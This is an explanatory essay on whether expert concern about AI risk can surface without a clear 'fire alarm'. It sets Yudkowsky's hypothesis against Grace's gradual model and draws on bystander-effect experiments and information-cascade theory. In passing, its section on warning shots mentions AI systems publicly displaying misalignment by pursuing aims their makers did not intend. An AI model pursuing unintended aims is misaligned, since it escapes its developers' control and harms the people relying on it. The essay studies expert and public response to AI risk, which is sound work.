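# Whether expert concern about AI risk can become public through a visible signal

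## What is the fire alarm hypothesis?

The fire alarm hypothesis is the claim that no event will ever prompt people to act together on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) the way a fire alarm prompts them to act together on a fire. Eliezer Yudkowsky put it forward in an October 2017 essay. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. People who worry about AI have since disagreed about whether he was right and about what it would take for experts to voice their private fears.

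The comparison relies on the fact that most fire alarms ring when nothing is burning. Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there was a fire. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of one. Yet in a well-known 1968 experiment, people who saw smoke while with others often sat still and glanced at one another, whereas people who hear an alarm, according to Yudkowsky, get up and leave.

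He explains this by the embarrassment people risk when they react. Someone who walks out over a wisp of smoke may look easily frightened, but when the alarm rings, they can leave without standing out. If people hesitated over smoke because they thought a fire too unlikely to be worth the trouble, they should hesitate even more over an alarm, which is weaker evidence. They don't, so something else must hold them back. He thinks it is the fear of looking foolish, which people mistake for doubt about the fire.

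### The terms of the debate

Yudkowsky was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) similarly describes AI "general enough to do anything a human can do", which includes social skill as well as physics. A chess program that beats the world champion but cannot do a shop's accounts is not AGI. A single system that could do both and then learn the work of the shop's lawyer would be getting close. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

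Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a manager writes to ten employees separately to say that the office will close early on Friday. Each of them knows, but can't be sure that the others do, so anyone who packs up early may get odd looks. If she instead sends one email with all ten addresses visible, the early closing becomes common knowledge, and nobody gets odd looks for leaving.

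Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think the others do not. For example, a lecturer asks for questions when most of the students are lost. No student raises a hand because nobody else has, and each concludes that the rest have understood.

In this debate, a fire alarm is a signal after which everyone knows that everyone knows it is acceptable to act on a danger. This common knowledge would end pluralistic ignorance. Yudkowsky says that an alarm makes it socially safe to leave. He also describes it at one point as creating common knowledge that there is a fire, but the first description is better, because the second cannot be quite right if alarms are nearly always false.

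A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that gives evidence of worse to come. It need not work as a fire alarm. Writers on AI risk use the term loosely. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined it by its effect on governments, AI researchers and other people who matter. The entry *Warning shot* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, reserves the term for global catastrophes that make people worry about still larger ones. It notes that people sometimes use both "warning shot" and "fire alarm" more broadly, for any event that raises concern about a threat to humanity's future. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a later post on the same site, counts a public display of misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) as a warning shot, so long as it does not threaten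 humanity's survival.

If a warning shot is defined by its effect, one can no longer ask whether warning shots change minds, because an incident that changed nobody's mind would not count as one. Gwern's *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024) makes a related point about people who say they will start to worry once they see a warning shot. They are promising only to believe in the danger when something convinces them of it, which commits them to nothing. People will also disagree about whether a given incident is a warning shot or a minor bug with an easy fix. It is better to keep the incident separate from the response, as *Warning shots for AI existential risk* does by asking first whether a warning shot will occur and then whether effective action will follow.

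The distinction matters because Yudkowsky does not deny that there will be warning shots. He and Nate Soares answer "Maybe" in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that any such incident will be clear, and they say that the world has shrugged off the signs so far.

### Three claims in one

The hypothesis is easier to test in pieces. It contains three claims:

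1. Many experts are more worried about AI than they show.
2. No event before AGI itself will be an unmistakable sign of the danger.
3. Without such a sign, concern will stay hidden until it is too late to help.

Any of these claims can be false while the other two are true. Experts may be saying just what they think, so that those who sound calm are calm. A clear sign may still arrive. Or people may speak up even if no sign ever comes.

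Some evidence that experts hide their concern comes from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is one man's account, and it is unclear how many colleagues he had in mind. Yudkowsky's evidence in 2017 came from a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off while two kept quiet. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. The story suggests that the panel was less certain than it had sounded, but it doesn't show that anyone on it was afraid.

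On Yudkowsky's account, people hide their worry partly from themselves, since they experience embarrassment as uncertainty. To check for this, he asks readers to imagine that they think AGI has an even chance of arriving within some number of years, that everyone else on Earth thinks so too, and that everyone agrees on the right thing to do about it. If acting now feels much easier than it did before, doubt about the date was never what held them back. This self-deception makes the claim harder to test, because an anonymous survey can find researchers who knowingly hide their worry but will miss those who have talked themselves into feeling calm.

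Yudkowsky said, "So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period." He meant that even if there were warning signs, people could always dispute them, because a sceptic can reply to each new feat of AI that the task turned out to be easier than it looked. The only exception he made was for a running AGI.

He still allowed for a lot of public alarm. He thought that people might find it acceptable, very shortly before AGI arrived, to say that it was ten or fifteen years away, and that a general panic was possible, set off by something like a Hollywood movie and unrelated to how close AGI really was. Newspapers full of frightened experts would therefore not refute him, because his standard for a fire alarm was a sign that "everyone knows and agrees on". Hardly any danger has a sign like that. The claim that AGI will not have one is therefore probably true, but it tells us little about AI unless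 the lack of such a sign keeps people silent.

The hypothesis depends mostly on its remaining claim, the prediction of lasting silence. This prediction follows from the absence of a clear sign only if nothing less than a clear sign will get people talking. Yudkowsky supports that assumption mostly with observations about habit. He recalls that in the early years of his institute, people who planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. He expected the same delay from researchers who meant to work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend) once AGI was closer. He was arguing against these researchers, and he advised them to start at once, whether or not they felt nervous.

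He also appeals to what he calls the law of continued failure. He argues that a country foolish enough to protect bank accounts with nine-digit passwords will not become sensible after a hundred million of them leak. This obstacle is separate from embarrassment, because an alarm might make it respectable to worry about AI and still leave governments handling the matter badly.

### Grace's gradual model

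Katja Grace (2021) gave the fullest reply in *Beyond fire alarms*, published that September. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had helped run a large survey of machine learning experts. She agreed "with about half" of what Yudkowsky had written and took no view on whether a fire alarm for AGI would ever come. She objected that people do not need one, for AI or for anything else, including fires.

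When people in a group smell burning, one of them usually asks, in a light tone, whether anyone else can smell it. A second person says yes and asks if it's smoke, and a third gets up to look. Each of them shows a little concern, sees how the others react, and then shows a little more or lets it drop. Fear of embarrassment slows this process, and Grace accepts that people on average do less about a risk when others are watching. But they still do something, and across many people concern slowly builds.

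The first person to leave the building stakes his reputation on there being a fire. Those who stay behind now think a fire is more likely and know that the others do too, so leaving becomes less embarrassing. After a few people have left, a nervous person can join the group in the parking lot without standing out. Grace suspects that by this stage, fear of looking afraid is no longer the main influence on people's behavior. They can choose between two groups, each of which thinks poorly of the other.

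She compares this to a society that believes the earth is flat. No event makes the earth's roundness so obvious that anyone could assert it without embarrassment, though such an event would be convenient. The society can still end up much closer to the truth as evidence builds up, people argue, and a few risk embarrassment by saying the earth is round.

Grace also doubts that real fire alarms work in the way Yudkowsky's argument needs. In one filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. When alarms do empty a building, she thinks they do it by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise, and giving cautious people something to point to besides their own nerves. In a school or dormitory, they also carry the authority of someone who will be annoyed if people stay. This weakens Yudkowsky's short argument about smoke. If people leave because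 of the noise or the authority behind the alarm, their leaving on weak evidence of fire does not show that only shame had kept them in their seats.

This does not mean that things will go well. Grace admits that the usual process is not obviously up to the challenge of AI, and in a footnote she says she suspects that the coordinated moment to act will come too late. A defender of Yudkowsky could argue that the lack of fire alarms for most dangers may be why societies so often respond late.

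### Where the two accounts part

Both accounts predict that experts will look calmer than they are, so finding such experts does not show which account is right. The two differ in what they predict over time. If Yudkowsky is right, each advance in AI should leave people about as unsure as before, and the gap between what experts think and what they say should stay about as wide. If Grace is right, the gap should narrow gradually, first among friends and in small groups, where speaking up carries little social risk, and only later in public.

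On Grace's account, a person who risks ridicule by speaking early should also make it easier for the next person to speak, even when nobody has learned anything new about AI. Yudkowsky granted that more respected scientists might come forward and that this might change things, but he could not see exactly how.

Yudkowsky and Grace also disagree about whether public concern is informative. Yudkowsky expected that a general panic, if one came, would match the real timing of AGI only by chance. Grace thinks public worry, though slow and muffled, follows the evidence to some degree.

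If experts suddenly began speaking frankly about AI risk without a new sign that everyone accepts, that would count directly against Yudkowsky's prediction of lasting silence. It would also fit poorly with Grace's slow ratchet, although her remarks about the first person out of the door allow for a rush. The hardest outcome to interpret would be concern that rises steadily but too slowly to matter, because Grace would be right about the process and Yudkowsky about how it ends.

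### Events, public acts and triggers

"Signal" can mean an event, a public act by experts, or a trigger set up in advance. Yudkowsky's examples are mostly events. One is the 2016 victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over a leading professional player of the board game Go. He thought it was real evidence about progress in AI, but anyone who disagreed could say that Go was easier than people had thought. The release of the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022 came closer to being a fire alarm, at least for some observers. According to the explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, it raised public awareness of AI, and much more attention to AI safety followed. This was a large effect, but it did not create common knowledge that it is time to act.

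A public act by experts works differently, because someone else takes responsibility for the judgment. Grace thinks that the physicist Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was. A listener could point to Hawking instead of interpreting a technical result and defending her interpretation to colleagues. Open letters and resignations such as Coxon's are also public acts of this kind. The post *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, published on the EA Forum in April 2023, uses one term for the effect of both kinds of event. The term means a point after which concern among the relevant audiences is so high that extreme measures become possible, "though not inevitable", and the possible causes include new books about AI risk and failures of AI systems.

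A literal fire alarm is a trigger: someone decides how much smoke should set it off, and someone else makes the rule that people must leave when it rings. They do this before there is a fire, when caution is not embarrassing. An AI equivalent might be a test result that companies and governments had agreed beforehand to treat as a reason to stop. Yudkowsky's doubts about events do not apply to such an alarm, but he also objected that if anyone proposed one, the next person to propose one would say something completely different. Grace answers that such an alarm need not measure the risk accurately, provided that people have accepted its authority before it rings.

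## Do people in a group stay quiet when they see danger?

Yudkowsky's argument draws on an experiment that the social psychologists Latané and Darley reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They sat students in a small room with a questionnaire and, after a few minutes, let in white smoke through a vent. They watched through a one-way mirror to see whether anyone would come out and report it, and stopped after six minutes. By then the smoke had filled the room and some people were coughing.

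Of the 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two actors who had been told to ignore it, and only one of the ten reported it. The remaining 24 students sat in eight groups of three, with no actors, and someone reported the smoke in three of those groups (38%).

The 38% is the share of groups in which someone reported the smoke, though some later accounts give it as the share of people who did. A group of three has three chances to produce a report. If each member had behaved like a student alone, 75% of whom reported the smoke, the chance of all three staying silent would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%, so about 98% of groups should have reported it. The 75% is rough because it comes from only 24 people, but even if the true rate were 50%, seven in eight groups should have reported the smoke. Three people acting independently would do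 as badly as these groups only if each had about a 15% chance of reporting it.

The result with the actors is less troubling than the result with the groups of three students, though it looks more dramatic. Grace finds it unsurprising, because people in groups normally share information and partly defer to one another, and two calm companions are some evidence that there is no danger. In the groups of three, nobody had been told to stay calm, and the students misled one another unintentionally.

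### Why the students stayed in their seats

Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking afraid, so each hid some unease and the others mistook them for calm. The psychologist Dominic Abrams later reran part of the experiment on film but never wrote it up. He told Grace that people were always slower to respond when they had company. One woman who stayed in the smoke said afterwards that she had been looking for a reaction from someone else and "kind of needed prodding".

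Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, in which people take the calm of others as evidence that the smoke is harmless, without anyone needing to feel ashamed. Both explanations can be true at once, but they call for different remedies. Someone who is hiding fear needs to know that it is acceptable to show it, while someone who has concluded that the smoke is steam needs a reason to reconsider.

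The students' later accounts fit the second explanation better. Those who had not reported the smoke all said they had rejected the idea of a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapor from the air conditioning, several thought it was smog, and two students from different groups suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little or no attention to the other people in the room.

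This is a problem for the fire alarm hypothesis. If the students described their own beliefs accurately, they had no hidden fear for an alarm to bring into the open, and an anonymous poll in the fifth minute would have found that they thought the smoke was steam. This also wasn't pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense, because the students no longer believed, if they ever had, that there was a fire.

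Yudkowsky could reply that they had talked themselves into believing there was little danger, as his account predicts. Their testimony is weak, because they were wrong that the others had no influence on them. Grace also thinks someone who saw ambiguous evidence and wanted, at some level, not to seem scared might behave this way. But if he is right that embarrassment changes what people believe, then experts who have gone through the same process now sincerely think there is little danger. Making it respectable to worry would not lead them to warn anyone unless they also went back to the evidence.

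Diffusion of responsibility, the feeling that acting is somebody else's job, is another possible explanation. Yudkowsky named it as one of the two main causes of inaction in an earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*. But it doesn't explain the smoke-filled room experiment well, because each student could see that nobody had gone for help, and each was breathing the smoke.

Grace doubts that fear is central. She notices the same paralysis when nobody could take her for a coward, such as when wearing a cape in public or correcting a professor's equation in front of the class. She expects she would also find it hard to get up from a questionnaire if hundred-dollar bills seemed to be falling past the window. The common element may be a dislike of doing anything conspicuous. One version of this idea is that walking out of a group in effect invites the others to follow, and it is painful when nobody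 does.

Grace suggests a way to test whether people stay in a smoky room because they fear looking afraid or because they fear making a failed bid for others to leave with them. Suppose someone says, "I'm just going to go outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." Saying this should make it harder to leave if people mainly fear looking afraid, but easier if they mainly fear a failed bid, because it tells the others that they need not come. Grace's intuition is that it would make leaving easier, which an experiment could test.

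Outside the laboratory, fear of looking afraid always pushes a group toward too little concern, while dislike of standing out pushes people toward whatever the group already does. In an office where nearly everyone was worried about AI, dislike of standing out would keep the calm people quiet. Grace guesses that the pressure against showing fear is somewhat stronger overall, but less consistent than Yudkowsky's argument requires.

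The groups may not have been making a mistake, since the smoke was harmless and people on their own may be too jumpy. Latané and Darley considered a version of this idea, in which company makes people braver. They rejected it because company had changed what the students thought the smoke was, not how much danger they said they could stand. Grace is less sure that these can be clearly separated, because wanting to be brave might itself lead people to think the smoke is steam.

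### When bystanders cannot see one another

In a second experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) prevented participants from reading other people's faces. Students at New York University sat in separate rooms and discussed the problems of college life over an intercom. Each heard one or more other students, whose voices were all recorded. One of these students mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures. Later he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and said he was going to die, and after 125 seconds his voice cut out. The intercom carried only one voice at a time, so the listener could not find out what anyone else was doing.

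| Bystanders, including the student | Students tested | Left to get help before the voice cut out | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one bystander would have helped by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses the same arithmetic as before and treats the bystanders as independent, which is reasonable here because none of them could see or hear the others react. Each student was much less likely to act when they thought more people were listening, but the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the fit hardly changed. With so few students, it must be partly luck that the chances were so similar. Help would also have come later from a larger group. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds, a single bystander would have acted about half the time,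 while nobody in a group of five would have acted.

Yudkowsky claimed in *Bystander Apathy* that the more people witness an emergency, the lower the chance that any of them will respond. This was true in the smoke-filled room experiment, but in the seizure experiment it was true only for the first minute. The most obvious difference is that the students in the smoke-filled room could see one another sitting still. The comparison is imperfect because a choking man is harder to explain away than vapor from a vent, but it suggests that other people's visible calm discourages a response more than their mere presence does.

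Many of the students who failed to help had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping and were still torn between guilt at doing nothing and worry about overreacting and making fools of themselves, or ruining the experiment. Knowing that others were listening reduced the guilt but not the worry. On this reading, embarrassment helped keep people in their rooms, but it does not explain why larger groups did worse, since anyone who came out would have faced the same experimenter in every condition.

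These students are a better model than the ones in the smoke experiment for the claim that experts are more worried than they show, because they believed the emergency was real and were frightened, but did nothing.

### What later studies found

Darley and Latané began this work after newspapers reported that 38 neighbors had watched the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping. That story has not held up, and Barleben and O'Mahony write in *Bystander Effect*, a textbook chapter on the research, that it is unclear whether any neighbor heard her cries and failed to alert the authorities. The laboratory finding has held up better. When Latané and Steve Nida pooled the existing studies in 1981, people had helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons.

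However, the average effect is much smaller than the one in the smoke-filled room. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others lowered helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If people report smoke 75% of the time when alone, an effect of this size would lower each person's chance of reporting it in a group to a little over 60%. At least one of three such people, acting independently, would still report it about 94% of the time.

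Fischer and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which they think people recognize faster and more clearly. It was weaker when the bystanders were not strangers, and when they were ordinary participants instead of actors told to do nothing. In a study described by Barleben and O'Mahony, women who watched footage of a man attacking a woman said they would be more likely to step in if they were among other women, and less likely if they were among men.

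Outside the laboratory, *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined 219 public arguments and fights recorded by street cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 91% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim. The odds that somebody would step in rose by about 10% with each additional bystander. An older study of police files found a bystander mediation rate of only 11%, but *The Helpful Bystander* (Discover Society, 2019) points out that such files leave out conflicts that bystanders settled before the police heard of them.

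The camera study does not refute the laboratory work, because it did not test whether each person was less likely to help when others were present. Philpot and colleagues do not say it does. On average, about 16 bystanders were at a conflict and fewer than four stepped in, so most people did nothing even though victims nearly always got help. The footage came from city centers full of bars and restaurants, and the study counted even a calming gesture as help. Still, it is hard to conclude from these figures that crowds are paralyzed.

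### Do fire alarms get people out?

Yudkowsky contrasts people who sit in smoke with people who hear an alarm and leave. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, tested whether people leave when they hear an alarm. They gave 150 people a dull picture-matching task, half of them in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it, and set off a fire alarm after ten minutes. Some participants were alone. Others had a companion, either an actor or a virtual figure, who walked out when the alarm rang or glanced at it and carried on with the task.

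Only 26 of the 50 people who were alone went to the exit, compared with 38 of 50 whose companion left and 9 of 50 whose companion stayed. People took the virtual alarm less seriously, but the pattern was at least as strong in the real room. The published odds ratios imply that 17 of 25 people in the real room left when alone, 23 of 25 when a companion left, and 3 of 25 when a companion stayed.

One indifferent stranger still influenced people when the alarm was sounding, so the alarm did not make it socially safe to leave. It worked more like smoke, as an ambiguous sign that people interpreted by looking at whoever was next to them. This supports Grace's case, since a single person walking out made a large difference without any new evidence of fire. It is also a reason for pessimism that Yudkowsky did not raise. Even if AI produced an unmistakable signal, people might ignore it as long as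 their colleagues did.

Laboratory participants may stay because they assume that the experimenter will deal with any real emergency. In a student thesis at Lund University in Sweden, *The effects of a researcher's presence during VR experiments*, Siljehav Ozimek and Nilsson (2026) examined this with 54 people in virtual reality. More of them reacted to a fire alarm when the researcher had left the room. This makes the low response rates in such experiments a little less worrying, but it also suggests that people are less likely to react when somebody else seems to be in charge.

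People are slow to leave in real fires too. *Human Response During Fire Events* (Khan, 2021), a review of research on behavior in fires, lists three reasons: they deny what is happening, they take the alarm for a test or a drill, and they are influenced by those around them. The most common first response to a fire is to tell other people about it. This is closer to the exchange of remarks in Grace's gradual model than to a crowd getting up together when a bell rings.

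According to accounts that Grace collected, a fire at the Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979 killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. Everyone else escaped. Ed Galea, an expert on evacuation, said that customers who had paid for their meals could see and smell the smoke and hear the alarms, but thought they had time to finish eating. Grace is unsure how well the evidence supports this explanation of the deaths. The victims were found close to the fire escape, so they had probably tried to get out eventually. *Social Influence in Emergency Situations* (Kinateder, 2012) reports that 27 of the victims of the 1999 fire in the Mont Blanc road tunnel in the Alps never left their vehicles.

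People respond much better to a person than to a bell. In the film Grace describes, people heard an alarm and waited for instructions, then moved quickly once someone in a vest told them to go. People often leave a building because someone with authority tells them to, or simply because someone else goes first. So the claim that "there is no fire alarm for AI" may be wrong about what is missing.

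### From a room to a profession

AI researchers differ from these students in ways that both support and weaken Yudkowsky's argument. The danger from AI is more like vapor from a vent than a street fight, because people who know the subject well disagree about whether it is a danger at all. The presence of others matters less when an emergency is clearly dangerous, so it should matter more here. But unlike the students' calm, which had no basis, a colleague's may come from years of work. Deferring to a colleague is therefore more reasonable, and an outsider will also find it harder to tell whether a researcher who defers has weighed the arguments or is just going along with the group.

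Researchers also have far more time than the students did, and they see new systems and new arguments every few months. Nobody who had failed to report the seizure within three minutes ever did so, which might suggest that people who stay quiet at first remain quiet, but those students learned nothing new after that point. Researchers can also raise a worry with one trusted friend first, and this should help, judging by the weaker effect among people who know each other. But their reputations are at greater risk, because they may work with the same people for decades, while a student who ran out of the room over some steam might never have seen the others again. Researchers' livelihoods may also depend on AI being safe, and the students had no such stake in the smoke being harmless.

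The encouraging results concern the chance that at least one person will act. One report was enough to end the emergency in the smoke-filled room, and one or two people can often break up a fight. With AI, somebody had already warned of the danger long before 2017, and that did not settle the matter. The outcome depends on how many others join in, so the finding that each person is less likely to act in a group is more relevant than the finding that someone usually acts.

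In these experiments, the companion who walked out in Kinateder and Warren's study is most like an expert who speaks up early. But the companion had an easier job, because the people who stayed behind only shrugged or kept working, whereas some respected AI researchers in effect argue that the alarm is faulty.

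## Why might experts copy one another's silence?

A whole profession can settle on the wrong answer even if nobody is embarrassed and everyone reasons well. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people set aside their own evidence and copy the choices of those before them. Two independent papers set out the idea in 1992.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each also has a private clue, all equally reliable, and 99 of the 100 clues favor B. The person with the one clue for A happens to arrive first and goes to A. The second person has a clue for B but can infer that the first had a clue for A. The two clues cancel out, so she falls back on her initial belief and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her clue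 was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people end up at A, although their clues taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Nobody in this story makes a mistake. If the second person had followed her own clue anyway, the third would have learned of it and gone to B, and so would everyone after him. But she was only looking for dinner, so she had no reason to do that for the benefit of strangers.

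### A quarter of groups get it wrong

The other paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), has a version that is easy to calculate. Suppose that researchers take turns to call a new technology dangerous or safe, and that each is equally likely to be true at the outset. Each researcher has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and sees the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them. Everyone gives the verdict that seems more likely to be true and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

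Suppose the technology is dangerous. The first researcher has only her own clue, so she follows it. The second can work out her clue from her verdict. He repeats that verdict if his own clue agrees with hers, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because the two clues cancel out.

| First clue | Second clue | Verdicts | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Danger | Dangerous, dangerous | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
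| Danger | Safe | Dangerous, dangerous (coin) | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105 |
| Danger | Safe | Dangerous, safe (coin) | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105 |
| Safe | Danger | Safe, dangerous (coin) | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105 |
| Safe | Danger | Safe, safe (coin) | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105 |
| Safe | Safe | Safe, safe | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

The first two researchers therefore both say "dangerous" with probability 0.49 + 0.105 = 0.595. They both say "safe" with probability 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195, and they disagree with probability 0.21.

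Two matching verdicts are enough to start a cascade. Suppose the third researcher has heard "safe" twice, but her own clue indicates danger. Two "safe" verdicts come up 19.5% of the time if the technology is dangerous and 59.5% of the time if it is safe. A danger clue comes up 70% of the time if it is dangerous and 30% if it is safe. Multiplying gives 0.195 × 0.7 = 0.137 for danger and 0.595 × 0.3 = 0.179 for safety. She therefore thinks there is a 43% chance of danger, so she says "safe". The fourth researcher knows she would have said this whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her. He does the same calculation and says "safe" too, as does everyone after him.

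If the first two researchers disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has begun is 0.21 after two people, 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.044 after four, and about 0.0004 after ten. Each new pair has the same chances as the first, so the share of groups that end up in the wrong cascade is 0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%.

A researcher who ignored all her colleagues would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching them hardly helps her, however many she watches. If 100 researchers had instead shared their clues and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong fewer than two times in 100,000.

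Both figures depend on simplifying assumptions. If people who are torn follow their own clue instead of tossing a coin, as in the later review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), the share of groups that go wrong falls to about 16%. The figure for pooling assumes that the clues are independent, but AI researchers who trained in the same places and read the same papers will share some errors, which pooling doesn't remove.

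Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) suggest tonsillectomy as a real case of such copying. Doctors removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely, without controlled studies to support the practice. In 1938, the rate of the operation ranged from half the national rate in some regions of England to three times the national rate in others, and only local medical opinion seemed to account for the difference. We would expect this pattern if doctors in each place had copied a few early colleagues, although they may also have had the same teachers.

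### How little it takes to end a cascade

In the example, an onlooker who sees two "safe" verdicts should put the chance of danger at 25%. After 2,000 more "safe" verdicts, the agreement looks more impressive, but the estimate should still be 25% because the later researchers were copying and their verdicts add no evidence.

As a result, weak evidence can break a cascade if everyone sees it. Suppose a researcher with a danger clue puts the chance of danger at 43%. A public test result pointing to danger would take her past 50% even if such results were right only 57% of the time, less often than any one researcher's private clue. She would then say "dangerous", while a colleague with a safe clue would still say "safe". Verdicts would again depend on private clues, so later researchers could learn from them. The group would have another chance to get the answer right, though it might settle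 on the wrong one again.

A better-informed person can have the same effect. Someone whose clues are right 80% of the time should trust a danger clue over any number of copied "safe" verdicts. If her colleagues know how good her information is, her dissent will also lead them to use their own clues.

A better-informed researcher can make the group less accurate, however, if she speaks first. Suppose her clues are right 72% of the time, slightly more often than everyone else's. When the second researcher's clue conflicts with hers, he now defers to her instead of tossing a coin, and everyone else defers too. The group is then wrong 28% of the time, compared with 25% when all are equally well informed. The 2021 review cites the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, as avoiding this problem by having its judges vote from least to most senior.

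The most powerful remedy is for people to disclose their private clues. Suppose twenty researchers have been copying a "safe" verdict, but fourteen of them had danger clues and six had safe ones. Each of the eight extra danger clues multiplies the odds of danger by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, so starting from even odds, danger is nearly 900 times as likely as safety. Even one disclosed danger clue would break the cascade, as long as people believed it. But a researcher has to say what she saw, because announcing that she agrees with her colleagues adds no information.

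Yudkowsky argued that no sign short of AGI itself would be unmistakable. But if a cascade were keeping researchers calm, even a slightly informative sign would be enough to end it. For the cascade to continue, a sceptic who said that Go was easier than people had thought would have to explain away nearly all of AlphaGo's value as evidence.

Fragility also distinguishes cascades from other kinds of conformity. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when people conform because others punish dissent, the conformity becomes harder to break as more people join in, whereas a cascade stays as fragile as it was at the start. If researchers stayed calm through years of public evidence of danger, copying alone would be a poor explanation.

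### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the best-known test in 1997. Six people took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each had privately seen one ball, which pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time, and had heard the earlier guesses. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports that a cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of 45 rounds, and formed and then broke in another 27%. People whose own ball contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, although in theory they never should.

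The people who went along may not have been reasoning as the theory describes. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) reports a separate test in which the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained people's guesses much better than correct reasoning about probabilities did.

Cascades rarely last in longer lines. Goeree and colleagues ran 322 rounds with 20 or 40 people in line. A cascade formed in every round, but the first one survived to the end in only 25. The others broke, and often re-formed and broke again. In 84% of breaks, the person who broke the cascade had seen a ball that contradicted it, so the others were right to take notice. The next cascade was correct more than 21% of the time after a wrong one broke, and wrong less than 6% of the time after a correct one broke.

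Real people are therefore more stubborn than the people in the model, and groups benefit from this. That is a reason to doubt that a few early verdicts could mislead thousands of AI researchers for decades. But a player knows exactly how much to trust a colored ball, while a researcher may have much less confidence in a vague worry about a future technology. The players also earned nothing by agreeing with one another. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the basic experiment and added a version that rewarded conformity, to imitate proceedings in which people benefit from making the same report as everyone else. They observed substantial cascades.

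### Nobody announces that they are silent

In all these experiments, everyone hears every guess. But when a researcher says nothing about AI risk, her colleagues can't tell whether she studied the question and found nothing to worry about or never thought about it.

Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011), in *Aggregate information cascades*, analyzed a model closer to this situation. People decide in turn whether to act. Each person sees how many others have acted so far, but does not know how many have declined or their own place in line. People who reason correctly can then fall into a cascade of action but never into one of inaction. If everyone stayed inactive whenever they saw that nobody had acted, nobody would ever act. Seeing no action would then not be evidence of anything, so a person with a private clue in favor of acting should follow it. If the action is a public warning about AI,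 the model implies that experts could copy one another's warnings but would have no good reason to copy one another's silence.

People do it anyway. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck tested the model on 195 people in London in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*. Acting meant investing in a project that might be good or bad, and participants' clues about the project were right 70% of the time. They said what they would do for each possible clue and number of earlier investors. The table shows their choices when nobody had invested yet.

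| Group size | Share who invested with a favorable clue | Share predicted by theory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 100% |
| 10 | 46% | 100% |
| 19 | 41% | 100% |

In the groups of 10 and 19, slightly more than half of people's choices were to stay inactive regardless of their clue. This is surprising because people in most cascade experiments give their own clue too much weight, not too little. It is the best laboratory evidence that people copy silence. But people lost almost nothing by making this mistake. In a group of 19, a person who has a favorable clue and sees no one invest should think the odds that the project is good are barely better than even (1.001 to 1). The experiment doesn't show that people would ignore their own clue if more depended on it.

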